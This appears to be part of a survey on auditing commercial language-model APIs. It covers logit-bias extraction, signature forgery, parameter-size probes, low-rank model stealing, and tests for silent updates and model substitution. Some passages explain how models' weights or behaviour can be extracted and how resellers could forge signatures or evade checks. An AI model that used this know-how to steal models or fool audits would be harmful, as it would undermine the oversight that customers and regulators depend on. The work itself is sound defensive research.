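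If an API lets users add a bias to a token's logit, an auditor can measure the gaps between logits without seeing any log-probabilities. The auditor raises the bias on a token until it overtakes the model's top token, and the bias at that point equals the gap between their logits. Carlini and colleagues needed 3.7 queries per logit for the best version of this method, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

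Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, go further and recover the constant offset in the logits that log-probabilities don't reveal. In exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor any choice between biased tokens. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and the spacing between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two. Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28 in one system, and 29.875 and 27.875 in another. Adding a bias of 2 to the first token and slightly more than 4 to the second brings both to about 32 in the first system and about 31.875 in the other. Just above 32, rounding erases the second token's tiny lead and produces a tie, which the first token may win by default. Below 32, where the spacing is finer, the lead survives and the second token wins. One well-chosen query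 thus distinguishes two systems that would be indistinguishable in exact arithmetic.

With this trick, Chen and Gong recovered the complete last layer of a tiny model with a 512-token vocabulary and width 64, using the chosen tokens alone. As before, the result was exact only up to an invertible matrix, and it took about 14,300 token choices per prompt. They also recovered individual logits from models of up to 4 billion parameters. They ran these tests on their own servers under fixed conditions. When they changed how many requests the server processed together, which varies constantly on a busy commercial endpoint, 15 of 16 recovered pairs of logits changed.

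### What the width is worth to an auditor

If a provider claims to serve a model of width 4,096 but an auditor finds that the outputs span 5,000 dimensions, the claimed model cannot have produced all of them. The provider could be using a wider model, or a router that alternates between models, since the outputs of two models of width 4,096 can together span up to 8,192 dimensions.

A match in width proves much less than a mismatch, because different models can have the same width. LLaMA 7B, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B all have width 4,096. A provider can also fake a larger width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look like a model of width 1,024 by adding extra columns to its last layer and feeding them random noise too faint to affect the answers noticeably.

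### Signatures in the log-probabilities

The slice that a model's outputs occupy distinguishes it from other models better than the slice's dimension does. In the toy model, the logits of C and D always average to the logit of A. Log-probabilities have the same property, because they differ from the logits by the same constant for every token. A model with 100,000 tokens and width 4,096 has about 96,000 independent relations like this, and they differ from one model to another. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* proposed using these relations as a signature. Anyone who knows the slice can check whether a set of log-probabilities came from the model, even without seeing the prompt.

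This signature is easy to forge. A reseller that extracts the slice through the original provider's API, as in the 2024 attack, can adjust the outputs of a cheaper model until they satisfy every relation. Finlayson and colleagues found a constraint that is much harder to imitate. Nearly all current models normalise the hidden state just before the last layer, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates the sphere, so the logits lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. The researchers altered outputs from several open models to satisfy one another's linear relations, then measured their distance from each model's ellipse. The outputs were always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The ellipse also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from a checkpoint saved shortly before the end of training.

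To forge this signature by the known method, a reseller would first have to find the ellipse, which has about d²/2 unknown coefficients. The queries would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's September 2025 prices. For a model with 70 billion parameters, priced like GPT-4 Turbo, they would cost $16 million. The time needed to then solve for the coefficients grows with the sixth power of the width and, by extrapolation from small cases, would be thousands of years for a model of that size. But nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible.

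Checking the signature requires the secret ellipse, so an auditor needs the provider's cooperation. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law requiring providers to deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes about whether a model produced a harmful output. Someone could still cheat by splicing together genuine log-probabilities from unrelated answers. The ellipse also depends only on the last layer and the normalisation before it, so a provider can retrain the earlier layers without changing the signature. Checking the ellipse would therefore give strong evidence about whether a provider had substituted a cheaper model, but might reveal nothing about a quiet update.

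### Estimating size from obscure facts

All these methods except the timing one require log-probabilities or a logit bias. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates a model's number of parameters from its text responses alone. The method tests obscure facts, such as the founding year of a provincial museum, because a model has to store them, whereas it can work out the answer to a reasoning problem. Li put 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity to models from 27 companies and later dropped 89 ambiguous questions. Among 93 open models of known size, the score rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the score followed the total number of parameters more closely than the number used per token.

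Li presents the facts a model has stored as a lower bound on its size, since experiments suggest that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. On its own, this bound is very weak. A founding year carries about 9 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, 1,400 of them would fit into about 6,300 parameters. The useful estimates come from calibrating against open models, which assumes that closed models store as much knowledge per parameter as open ones.

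Size estimates are much less accurate for some open models than for others. Li predicted the size of each of 93 open models from the other 92. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, but the method estimated Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at 18 billion. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction. For GPT-5.5, it runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, and only two of the open models used to fit the curve have more than one trillion.

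Refusals distort the result further, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that doesn't know. These are Li's estimates for four successive versions of Claude Opus without extended reasoning:

| Version | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|
| 4.5 | 892 billion |
| 4.6 | 1.3 trillion |
| 4.7 | 538 billion |
| 4.8 | 236 billion |

Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds. The figures can also be too high if the deployed system looks up facts in a database before answering, because the score then no longer measures the weights.

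A customer can use the test to detect a crude substitution. Replacing a model of 400 billion parameters with one of 8 billion would typically lower the score by about 27 points, but the test could not reliably distinguish a model of 70 billion from one of 150 billion. Knowing a model's width, depth or parameter count is of little use to the regulator, because these stay the same when further training removes the model's safeguards.

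### Copying behaviour without knowing the weights

Extracting W recovers parameters without reproducing the model's behaviour. A copy can also reproduce the behaviour without the parameters, giving the same answers as the original while working quite differently inside. Developers routinely make rough copies by training one model on another's answers, which raises questions of provenance. Theorists study when a copy's accuracy can be guaranteed.

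The most promising route to recovering a model's internals through queries is low logit rank. A model with this property is equivalent to a system whose state is a short list of numbers, and real models have it approximately. The narrow last layer restricts only the logits for the next token, while the table of logits covers whole continuations, so that layer does not explain the low rank. According to *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, OLMo-1b did not have low logit rank before training but developed it early in training.

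That paper also shows how the structure can be used to generate text. The researchers expressed a target prompt as a weighted sum of scrambled, meaningless prompts. They then continued the target prompt by querying OLMo-1b only on the scrambled prompts and adding up the logits with the same weights. The resulting next-token probabilities were closer to the real model's than an earlier training checkpoint's were. To find the weights, however, they had first queried the target prompt itself, followed by random tokens.

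The learning algorithm of Golowich and colleagues keeps a small set of beginnings for each position in the text and represents the remaining beginnings as weighted sums of them. It then compares its predicted logits with the real model's on sampled continuations. Whenever they disagree, it adds that continuation to its list of checks and starts again. Each disagreement reveals a new direction in the state space, so the number of disagreements per position is at most roughly the rank. The algorithm also keeps the weights small, because errors would otherwise grow exponentially with the length of the text.

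The learner's ability to choose its queries matters. Suppose a model writes 100 random bits and then a final bit, which records whether a secret subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones. The final bit is wrong 10% of the time. A model of logit rank 2 can behave this way, and finding the subset from its outputs is called the noisy parity problem. A few hundred samples contain enough information to determine the subset, but there are about 10³⁰ possible subsets, and computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can find the right one from samples alone.

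The problem becomes easy when the learner can make queries. The learner supplies 99 zeros and a single 1, asks for the final bit 25 times, and takes the majority answer, which shows whether the 1's position belongs to the subset. Testing all 100 positions this way takes 2,500 queries. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* relies on chosen beginnings for the same reason. An auditor who receives only a log of past conversations is a passive learner, and may be unable to extract the information in the log.

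The guarantee does not apply to real models, because the error of the low-rank approximation falls far more slowly with rank than the theorem requires. The singular values of the logit table also shrink slowly. In OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value is roughly proportional to i to the power −0.54. If the exponent is below −0.5, a fixed rank is enough for a given accuracy however large the table grows, but when the exponent is this close to −0.5, that rank can be enormous.

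An accurate copy would still be useful because an auditor could run any number of tests on it without paying the provider or revealing the questions. The results would apply to the original only where the two agree, and the theorem allows them to differ on a rare trigger phrase. Inspecting the copy's internals would not help the auditor understand the original's, because the algorithm builds the copy in its own form, which need not resemble the original's even if the original has exactly low rank.

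## Has the model changed since it was last tested?

A researcher repeating last spring's study can check whether the model has changed by comparing the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones, without knowing anything about the weights. This works even for a model that nobody outside the company has inspected, as long as someone saved suitable answers at the time.

Developers' documentation rarely shows whether a model has changed since it was last tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine model developers on how they disclose changes. Eight keep a public changelog, but fewer than half document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and only two publish a list of which dated version each general name points to. DeepSeek served ten successive releases under the name deepseek-chat over nineteen months. None of the nine developers gives outsiders a way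 to check that the system answering them is the one in the published safety evaluation. Six have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way, so an auditor may need permission to check independently.

The obvious way to check whether a model has changed is to run the same benchmark again. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a project called DailyBench did this for five models, four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Much of that money goes to questions that reveal little about small updates, because a model that answers a question correctly almost every time will usually still do so after a small update. Cheaper methods use prompts on which even a slight change in the model's weights shows up in the first token of the answer.

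### Border inputs

Suppose that only two tokens have a realistic chance of coming first, and that their logits differ by a gap g. At temperature T, the leading token has probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)). An update moves the two logits by slightly different amounts, which changes the gap and therefore p. Chauvin and colleagues derived how well the best possible test can detect such a change. For a small change in the weights in a given direction, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is

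SNR² = (1/T²) · Σ_i p_i (v_i − v̄)²,

where v_i is the rate at which the change moves the logit of token i and v̄ is the average of these rates, weighted by the probabilities p_i. With two tokens the sum reduces to p(1 − p)(v₁ − v₂)². The number of queries needed for given error rates is inversely proportional to SNR² and to the square of the size of the change.

Lowering the temperature has two opposing effects. It magnifies differences between logits, which contributes the factor 1/T², and it makes the leading token more likely to be sampled, which shrinks p(1 − p). The table gives p(1 − p)/T² for a tie and for a logit gap of 1, as between "red" and "blue" in the colour example.

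| Temperature | Tie (g = 0) | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.0000008 |

In a tie, both tokens keep a probability of one half at every temperature, so only the magnification remains. The paper's general theorem is that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio goes to zero if one token has the highest logit, and to infinity if two or more share it. The only exceptions are changes that move all the tied logits by exactly the same amount, which a random change has zero probability of doing.

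If an update lowers one of two tied logits by 0.1, an auditor who wants a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power needs about 4,300 queries to detect it at temperature 1, but about 45 at temperature 0.1. If the logits were 1 apart instead of tied, detecting the same shift at temperature 0.1 would take more than 100,000 queries.

Chauvin and colleagues call prompts with such a tie "border inputs". Two real numbers should almost never be exactly equal, but computers round. In BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to serve models, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two logits in that range often round to the same value. Small fluctuations in the server's arithmetic can also change which of two nearly tied logits is higher from one request to the next.

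### Tracking them through an API

The resulting method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), needs only text output and a temperature setting. The auditor first searches for border inputs by sending each of many one-token prompts three times at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one first token. A prompt that produces two first tokens equally often has a three-in-four chance of passing this filter. Sending each prompt three times is the best choice unless more than 75% of candidates are border inputs. If 1% are, finding one takes about 400 requests.

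The auditor then sends each chosen prompt 50 times and stores the answers as the reference. Each later check sends it three more times. In its simplest form, the test flags a change if either batch contains a token that the other lacks. For k tied tokens, n₁ reference answers and n₂ new ones, the false-alarm rate is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂.

With two tied tokens, 50 reference answers and 3 new ones, the probability of a false alarm is 2 × 2⁻⁵⁰ + 2 × 2⁻³, or about 25%. Almost all of this comes from the new answers, because all three are the same token a quarter of the time. If the tie breaks completely, so that one token now wins every time, the test misses the change only if the other token never appeared among the 50 reference answers, which has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

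A test with a 25% false-alarm rate would raise six false alarms a day if run hourly. An auditor can improve the test more by adding prompts than by spending the same money on more answers per prompt. In the experiments, ten answers to each of five prompts worked better than fifty answers to one. Chauvin and colleagues settled on five prompts with three answers each. For each prompt, they computed the total variation distance between the new answers and the reference, then compared the average over the five prompts with a threshold.

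If the reference is evenly split, a prompt scores 0.5 when its three new answers agree and 0.17 when they don't. When nothing has changed, all five prompts reach 0.5 by chance in one check out of 1,024. A threshold just below 0.5 would therefore cause eight or nine false alarms in a year of hourly checks, and would usually miss an update that broke only four of the five ties. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these updates but cause more false alarms.

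### Detecting one step of fine-tuning

The same group had built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure detectors' sensitivity. It produces altered versions of an open model, ranging from barely changed to ruined. Some versions are trained further, in the smallest case for a single step on a single conversation. Others have some weights deleted or random noise added to their weights. A detector gives each version a score, and the ROC AUC is the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

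On nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9. Hourly monitoring at that setting would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. Model Equality Testing, a black-box method that compares whole batches of longer answers, reached an AUC of only 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

An auditor with grey-box access can do better still by using log-probability tracking, the subject of the 2025 paper. The auditor sends the one-letter prompt "x" and records the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. The auditor then averages each token's log-probability over ten requests from each period and takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. A permutation test checks whether this difference is larger than noise would produce. It pools the responses, splits them at random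 many times, and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large.

| Method | Auditor sees | Models tested | AUC | Cost of hourly checks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | Text | 5 | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 5 | 0.67 | $146 |
| B3IT | Text | 9 | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 5 | 0.92 | $0.14 |

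The B3IT figures come from a larger set of models and a wider range of changes, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The benchmark questions performed fairly well on average, but they cost over two thousand times as much as log-probability tracking and were less sensitive to small changes. When Chauvin and colleagues deleted random or small weights, log-probability tracking reliably detected the change when one in every 1,024 weights was deleted. The algebra questions reliably detected it only when at least one in 16 was deleted, and Model Equality Testing only when at least half were.

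Fine-tuning usually adjusts all the weights, which slightly shifts the logits after every prompt, so even the prompt "x" can reveal training on an unrelated subject. Change detection should therefore also help against backdoors, because an auditor who could never guess a trigger phrase may still notice that someone has retrained the model since the reference was taken. TinyChange does not include backdoors, so its results do not test this.

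Training with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and learns a small correction to the weights, is harder to detect. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step, and every method struggled to detect it. An AUC of 0.9 is an average over changes that range from trivial to drastic, and it does not mean that a monitor is right 90% of the time. An auditor who checks hourly needs a false-alarm rate so low that a test with that AUC would usually miss many real changes.

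### Changes on commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also ran B3IT on live APIs. They searched 93 endpoints, found border inputs on 53, and checked those once a day for 23 days. To avoid reacting to chance, they counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints changed. One change matched a public record that the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size, on January 29, 2026. Two others may be related to a similar redirection of DeepSeek-V3. Nobody has confirmed the other five or knows how many changes the test missed, so its error rates on live endpoints remain unknown.

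Log-probability tracking has been tested for longer. Over more than four months, the researchers queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour and found 37 suspected changes. To flag a change, they compared adjacent 24-hour windows and required a jump of at least twelve standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation. All but three of the suspected changes were on endpoints serving open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the published weights never change. The researchers found no suspected changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

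Both methods depend on features that many endpoints lack. Of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, 23% returned log-probabilities. A later, larger search for border inputs covered 131 inexpensive endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. Two of the endpoints where it found none served open OpenAI models through Amazon's Bedrock service, which hid the models' reasoning, including the first token. Border inputs also depend on how a provider serves a model. Anthropic's endpoint for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dozens, but almost 15,000 requests to the Bedrock endpoint for the same model found none.

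The newest closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are harder to test this way because customers cannot lower the temperature. Where it stays at 1, a tie between tokens is barely more sensitive to changes in the model than a near-tie, so the auditor again needs thousands of queries to detect a small shift.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah et al., 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which works at ordinary temperatures but sends 800 short requests per check, about fifty times as many as B3IT. It converts each answer into a vector and, for each prompt, calculates the energy distance between the old answers and the new ones. This is twice the average distance between an old and a new answer, minus both the average distance between two old answers and the average distance between two new ones. It is zero when the two distributions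 are identical. Stability Monitor uses the same prompts for every model, so the auditor doesn't have to search for new ones after a change, as B3IT may require. In trials on their own server, the researchers changed the model, its version, its numerical precision and its serving software. Each change triggered an alarm at the next check.

### Noise in the server

Even at temperature 0, an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order in which the processor adds numbers, which can change the total because of rounding. Thinking Machines Lab, in a paper quoted by Willison (2025), identified varying server load as the main cause. Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly for two weeks and saw the log-probabilities fluctuate around steady averages.

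An auditor who collects the reference answers on a quiet night and the new ones on a busy afternoon may therefore mistake a difference in traffic for a change in the model. Collecting both over full days reduces this risk, which is one advantage of the 24-hour windows. Some software makes the arithmetic independent of batch size. A server that used it and also broke ties by a fixed rule would always give the same answer to a given prompt at temperature 0. B3IT would then have little variation to find, but a single different answer would prove that something had changed.

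Hardware changes are harder to classify. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint run by the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. A customer checking whether the host had substituted a cheaper model would call this a false alarm, but a researcher would not, because the new hardware might alter the study's results. Some endpoints also vary constantly. When Leshin and colleagues monitored the model Kimi K2 at several hosts in November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint counted as a change, while the endpoint of the model's developer, Moonshot, showed none.

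A test with a false-alarm rate of 1% raises about 88 false alarms a year if it is run every hour. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats repeated checks as a single long test. The auditor updates a running statistic after each check, raises the alarm the first time it exceeds a threshold, and sets the threshold to limit false alarms under normal conditions. With this method, small changes take longer to detect. Stability Monitor accumulates evidence in this way, and when its developers lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, it needed 18 checks to detect the change.

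### Anthropic's faults of 2025

Three separate bugs made Claude's answers worse in 2025. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists one that affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and another that began on August 26 and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 as well as Sonnet 4. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers and some answers contained stray characters or broken code. Even with full access to its own system, Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, and it credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate them.

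An outside monitor might not have done much better. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If the routing was random, the 15 requests in one B3IT check would have had an 11% chance of including even one affected answer. The fault later peaked at 16% of requests. If the faulty servers always chose the same one of two tied tokens, an even split would then have become 58 to 42, which is too small a shift to detect from three answers per prompt. B3IT is good at detecting an update that slightly alters the model behind every request, but an auditor would have to pool many checks to detect a fault that badly damages a few requests and leaves most answers unchanged.

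Other faults lie outside the API. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced this to three changes in its products and reported that the API was unaffected. One of the changes was a bug that repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Even a perfect test of the API would not have detected these faults, and a test of Claude Code using short prompts in new sessions would also have missed this bug.

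### What a flag leaves open

A flag is evidence that the distribution of answers has changed, but it doesn't show what caused the change. Flags appeared when Together replaced a whole model and when Parasail began using new hardware. An endpoint at the host Chutes was also flagged, although the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them differed, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

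The size of the signal is also a poor guide to the importance of the change. One training step on one harmless conversation can break a tie, while a provider could remove a filter against questions about nerve agents without affecting the answer to "x". The regulator therefore cannot treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the safeguards are still in place, and has to repeat the safety tests to learn whether a flagged change matters. Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar division for disclosure rules, under which a measurable drift in behaviour would oblige the provider to update its documentation and a significant shift in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation.

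Usually only the provider knows why a model changed. Chauvin and colleagues detected changes by tracking log-probabilities and asked several companies about them. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

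## Is the API serving the model it names?

If a provider substituted a cheaper model on the first day, the customer must compare the endpoint's answers with something other than its own past answers, which came from the same cheaper model. An equality test checks whether the endpoint's answers follow the same distribution as a batch of answers from a trusted reference. Identification picks, from a list of known models, the one that most probably wrote the answers. Both are harder under partial substitution, when the provider sends only, say, one request in ten to the cheaper model, because most of the answers are genuine.

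### Asking the model its name

An auditor can start by asking the endpoint which model it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked each of several open models, and quantized versions of them, such questions 500 times. The answers gave the family and the developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, but not the size or the precision. When asked directly about those details, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time. These questions would therefore not catch a provider that swaps a large model for a smaller one of the same family. A provider can also dictate the answer through the system prompt. "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" was generally enough to make models from other developers claim to be Llama.

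A wrong name does not prove a substitution either. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 320 trials with four reasoning models. The models gave the right family in 314 trials but never the exact model name, and an OpenAI model once called itself Claude Instant. Models without reasoning were easier to confuse. *STEMMA* (2026) tries to talk models into misstating who they are. In its experiments, most of the models that named another developer chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An endpoint sold as a lesser-known model may therefore be genuine even if it calls itself ChatGPT, though the customer has a reason to look further.

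### Comparing two samples of text

The standard equality test for text dates from 2024. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the audit as a two-sample problem. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a reference, for instance the published weights on the auditor's own computer, and tests for a difference between the two batches. Since long answers almost never recur word for word, the test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple one, the Hamming kernel k, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the two distributions is then the maximum mean discrepancy,

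MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are two independent answers from the reference and z and z′ are two from the endpoint.

Suppose the reference returns "the old red house" and "the old blue house", which agree in three positions. The endpoint returns "an old stone barn" and "an old stone house", which also agree in three. Across the two batches, the four possible pairs agree in 1, 2, 1 and 2 positions, or 1.5 on average. The estimate is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3. If both batches came from the same distribution, the estimate would be zero on average, and a permutation test shows how far above zero it could be by chance. But an average of zero doesn't show that the distributions are the same. The kernel compares one position at a time, so it cannot separate two systems that use the same tokens equally often at every position but combine them differently.

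In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 Wikipedia excerpts as prompts and collected an average of ten continuations of each. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and watermarked ones, whose word choice carries a hidden statistical signal. It was weakest at detecting the small difference between 32-bit and 16-bit weights. It detected nearly every swap between different models, though its power was only about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

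The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the samples looked like those of a Llama model with too little variety, which suggests an altered sampling setting as much as a different model. An equality test cannot tell these explanations apart.

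A later method, the rank-based uniformity test (RUT), needs only one answer from the endpoint per prompt. The auditor runs the claimed model locally to generate, for example, 100 answers to the same prompt, scores all 101 by how highly the claimed model ranks their tokens, and records where the endpoint's answer places. If the endpoint serves the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to land in any place from first to last. If its answers cluster near one end over many prompts, that is evidence that the model or how it is served differs.

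Model Equality Testing and RUT both check whether an API's outputs match one reference, so they can reject honest providers. *Forty Questions* cites an experiment in which a system prompt added by the host caused Model Equality Testing to reject honest models 67% of the time and RUT to reject them 53% of the time.

### Allowing for honest differences

Gao and colleagues made a first allowance for legitimate variation by accepting either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine and flagging an endpoint only if its answers differed from both. This controls the false-alarm rate but reduces statistical power somewhat. *API-TAIL*, from October 2026, expands the composite null hypothesis, the set of configurations accepted as genuine, to between 16 and 19. These cover different temperatures and cutoffs, a default system prompt, quantized weights, and penalties that make a model less likely to repeat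 tokens. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights and a graphics processor to run them on.

The method begins by scoring each answer under the claimed model. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. At each position t, the auditor takes the surprisal s_t of the token that the endpoint returned, subtracts the average surprisal H_t that the model would produce there, and adds up the differences over the answer. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

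z(T) = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²),

where σ_t² is the variance of the surprisal at position t and all the quantities depend on the temperature T. In the colour example, "yellow" has a surprisal of 2.41 at temperature 1. The average is 0.83 and the standard deviation 0.66, so the one-word answer "yellow" scores 2.4. At temperature 0.5 the same answer scores 4.6.

An auditor who assumed the wrong temperature would therefore mistake ordinary answers for foreign ones. To prevent this, the second step fits one temperature to the whole batch. The auditor tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the scores add up to nearly zero. A provider's penalties or system prompt also shift the whole batch, and the fitted temperature absorbs part of that shift. A few foreign answers change the fitted temperature only slightly. In one set of tests with a requested temperature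 of 0.5, replacing 10% of the answers with foreign ones moved the fitted value from about 0.50 to 0.57.

The third step counts the answers that still score above 3. An honest endpoint produces some too, so the auditor needs a threshold. For each legitimate configuration, the auditor generates answers locally, simulates 2,000 honest audits, and finds the count that at most 5% of those audits exceed. The auditor then uses the largest of these counts as the threshold. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 out of 200, so the test flags an endpoint with 8 or more.

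The developers tried the test on 26 endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it and appeared honest. The false-alarm rate was at or below 0.069 on every one. They had judged honesty from the providers' documentation and a check that the endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, so a secret substitution that escaped the test would have counted in its favour. To measure power, they mixed real answers from cheaper models into genuine ones. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. The ten combinations for Qwen3.8-27B include all three failures:

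| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Qwen3.6-27B is the previous release of the claimed model and the hardest substitute to distinguish from it. When the developer's own platform served Qwen3.6-27B, the test almost always missed the substitution in long answers, with a power of 0.07 even at 25% substitution and 400 requests. When another host served the same release, the test's power was 1.00 under those conditions. The difference must come from how the two hosts served the model, so an auditor cannot infer the test's power from the substitute's name alone.

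Adapted versions of two older tests, Model Equality Testing and RUT, did worse. When they were calibrated on the same legitimate configurations, both had zero power against 10% substitution, because thresholds high enough to avoid flagging honest providers were too high to detect the substituted answers. API-TAIL's results depend just as much on which configurations the auditor calls legitimate. Without the penalties, it falsely flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. It also flagged one host that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

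### Choosing from a list

Identification is more forgiving, because the true model only has to fit the answers better than the other candidates do. *Forty Questions* keeps a record of how often each of its 94 models gave each one-word answer. To score a model m, it adds up, over all the endpoint's answers,

log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 V)],

where n is the number of times m gave that answer before, N is the number of times m answered that question, and V is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. Suppose one model said "petrichor" in five of eight replies to "Name a smell", another never did, and V is 20. A reply of "petrichor" then has an estimated probability of 5.1/10 under the first model and 0.1/10 under the second, which favours the first by 51 to 1. Common answers separate the models much less.

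Asking each of the forty questions twice raises the method's accuracy from 92.5% to 96.9%. The records also work on other hosts. In a blind trial at the hosting company DeepInfra, the method identified all ten models using nearly all of the 96 available questions. A hidden system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, depending on its wording and the number of questions.

An audit of 96 endpoints on OpenRouter shows how differently identification and equality tests can judge the same answers. An equality test against other hosts of the same model flagged 22 endpoints. Eighteen of these still came out as the model they claimed to be. Only four endpoints, all among the 22, looked more like another model. Even those needed further work:

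- An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was a clear substitution. Its answers matched Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st of 94. In two of three replies it also named itself Gemma 4. For three test messages the bill listed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, exactly as at genuine Gemma 4 endpoints, whereas Maverick's tokenizer gives 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it served Meta's official release but did not address the token counts, and the endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter.
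- An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 looked like the older Kimi K2. But other hosts' Kimi K2.5 looked like Kimi K2 as well once the auditor switched off reasoning, so the likely cause is a setting.
- The endpoints for Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash remain unexplained. The first belongs to Mistral itself, which may be serving a newer release under the old name.

### Closed models

An auditor can run the published weights of any of these open models to produce reference answers that no provider controls. For GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, reference answers can come only from an API that the developer runs or authorises. An audit can then show that a reseller's answers match the official ones, but not that the official endpoint serves the model its documentation describes. If the developer quantized the model for everyone, the reference answers and the reseller's would change together, and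 only someone who had saved earlier answers could notice.

An auditor can check a reseller cheaply by comparing its API with the official one. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask both endpoints to pick a letter, number or colour from a fixed set, then compare how often each choice comes up. Their test combines the results from five such prompts. With 250 requests to the reseller, costing between $0.003 and $0.048, it had high statistical power in experiments with 240 pairs of claimed and substituted models. For some models, however, a small change in configuration also triggered a flag. Miao and colleagues state that the test alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from an added search tool or another change in the serving software.

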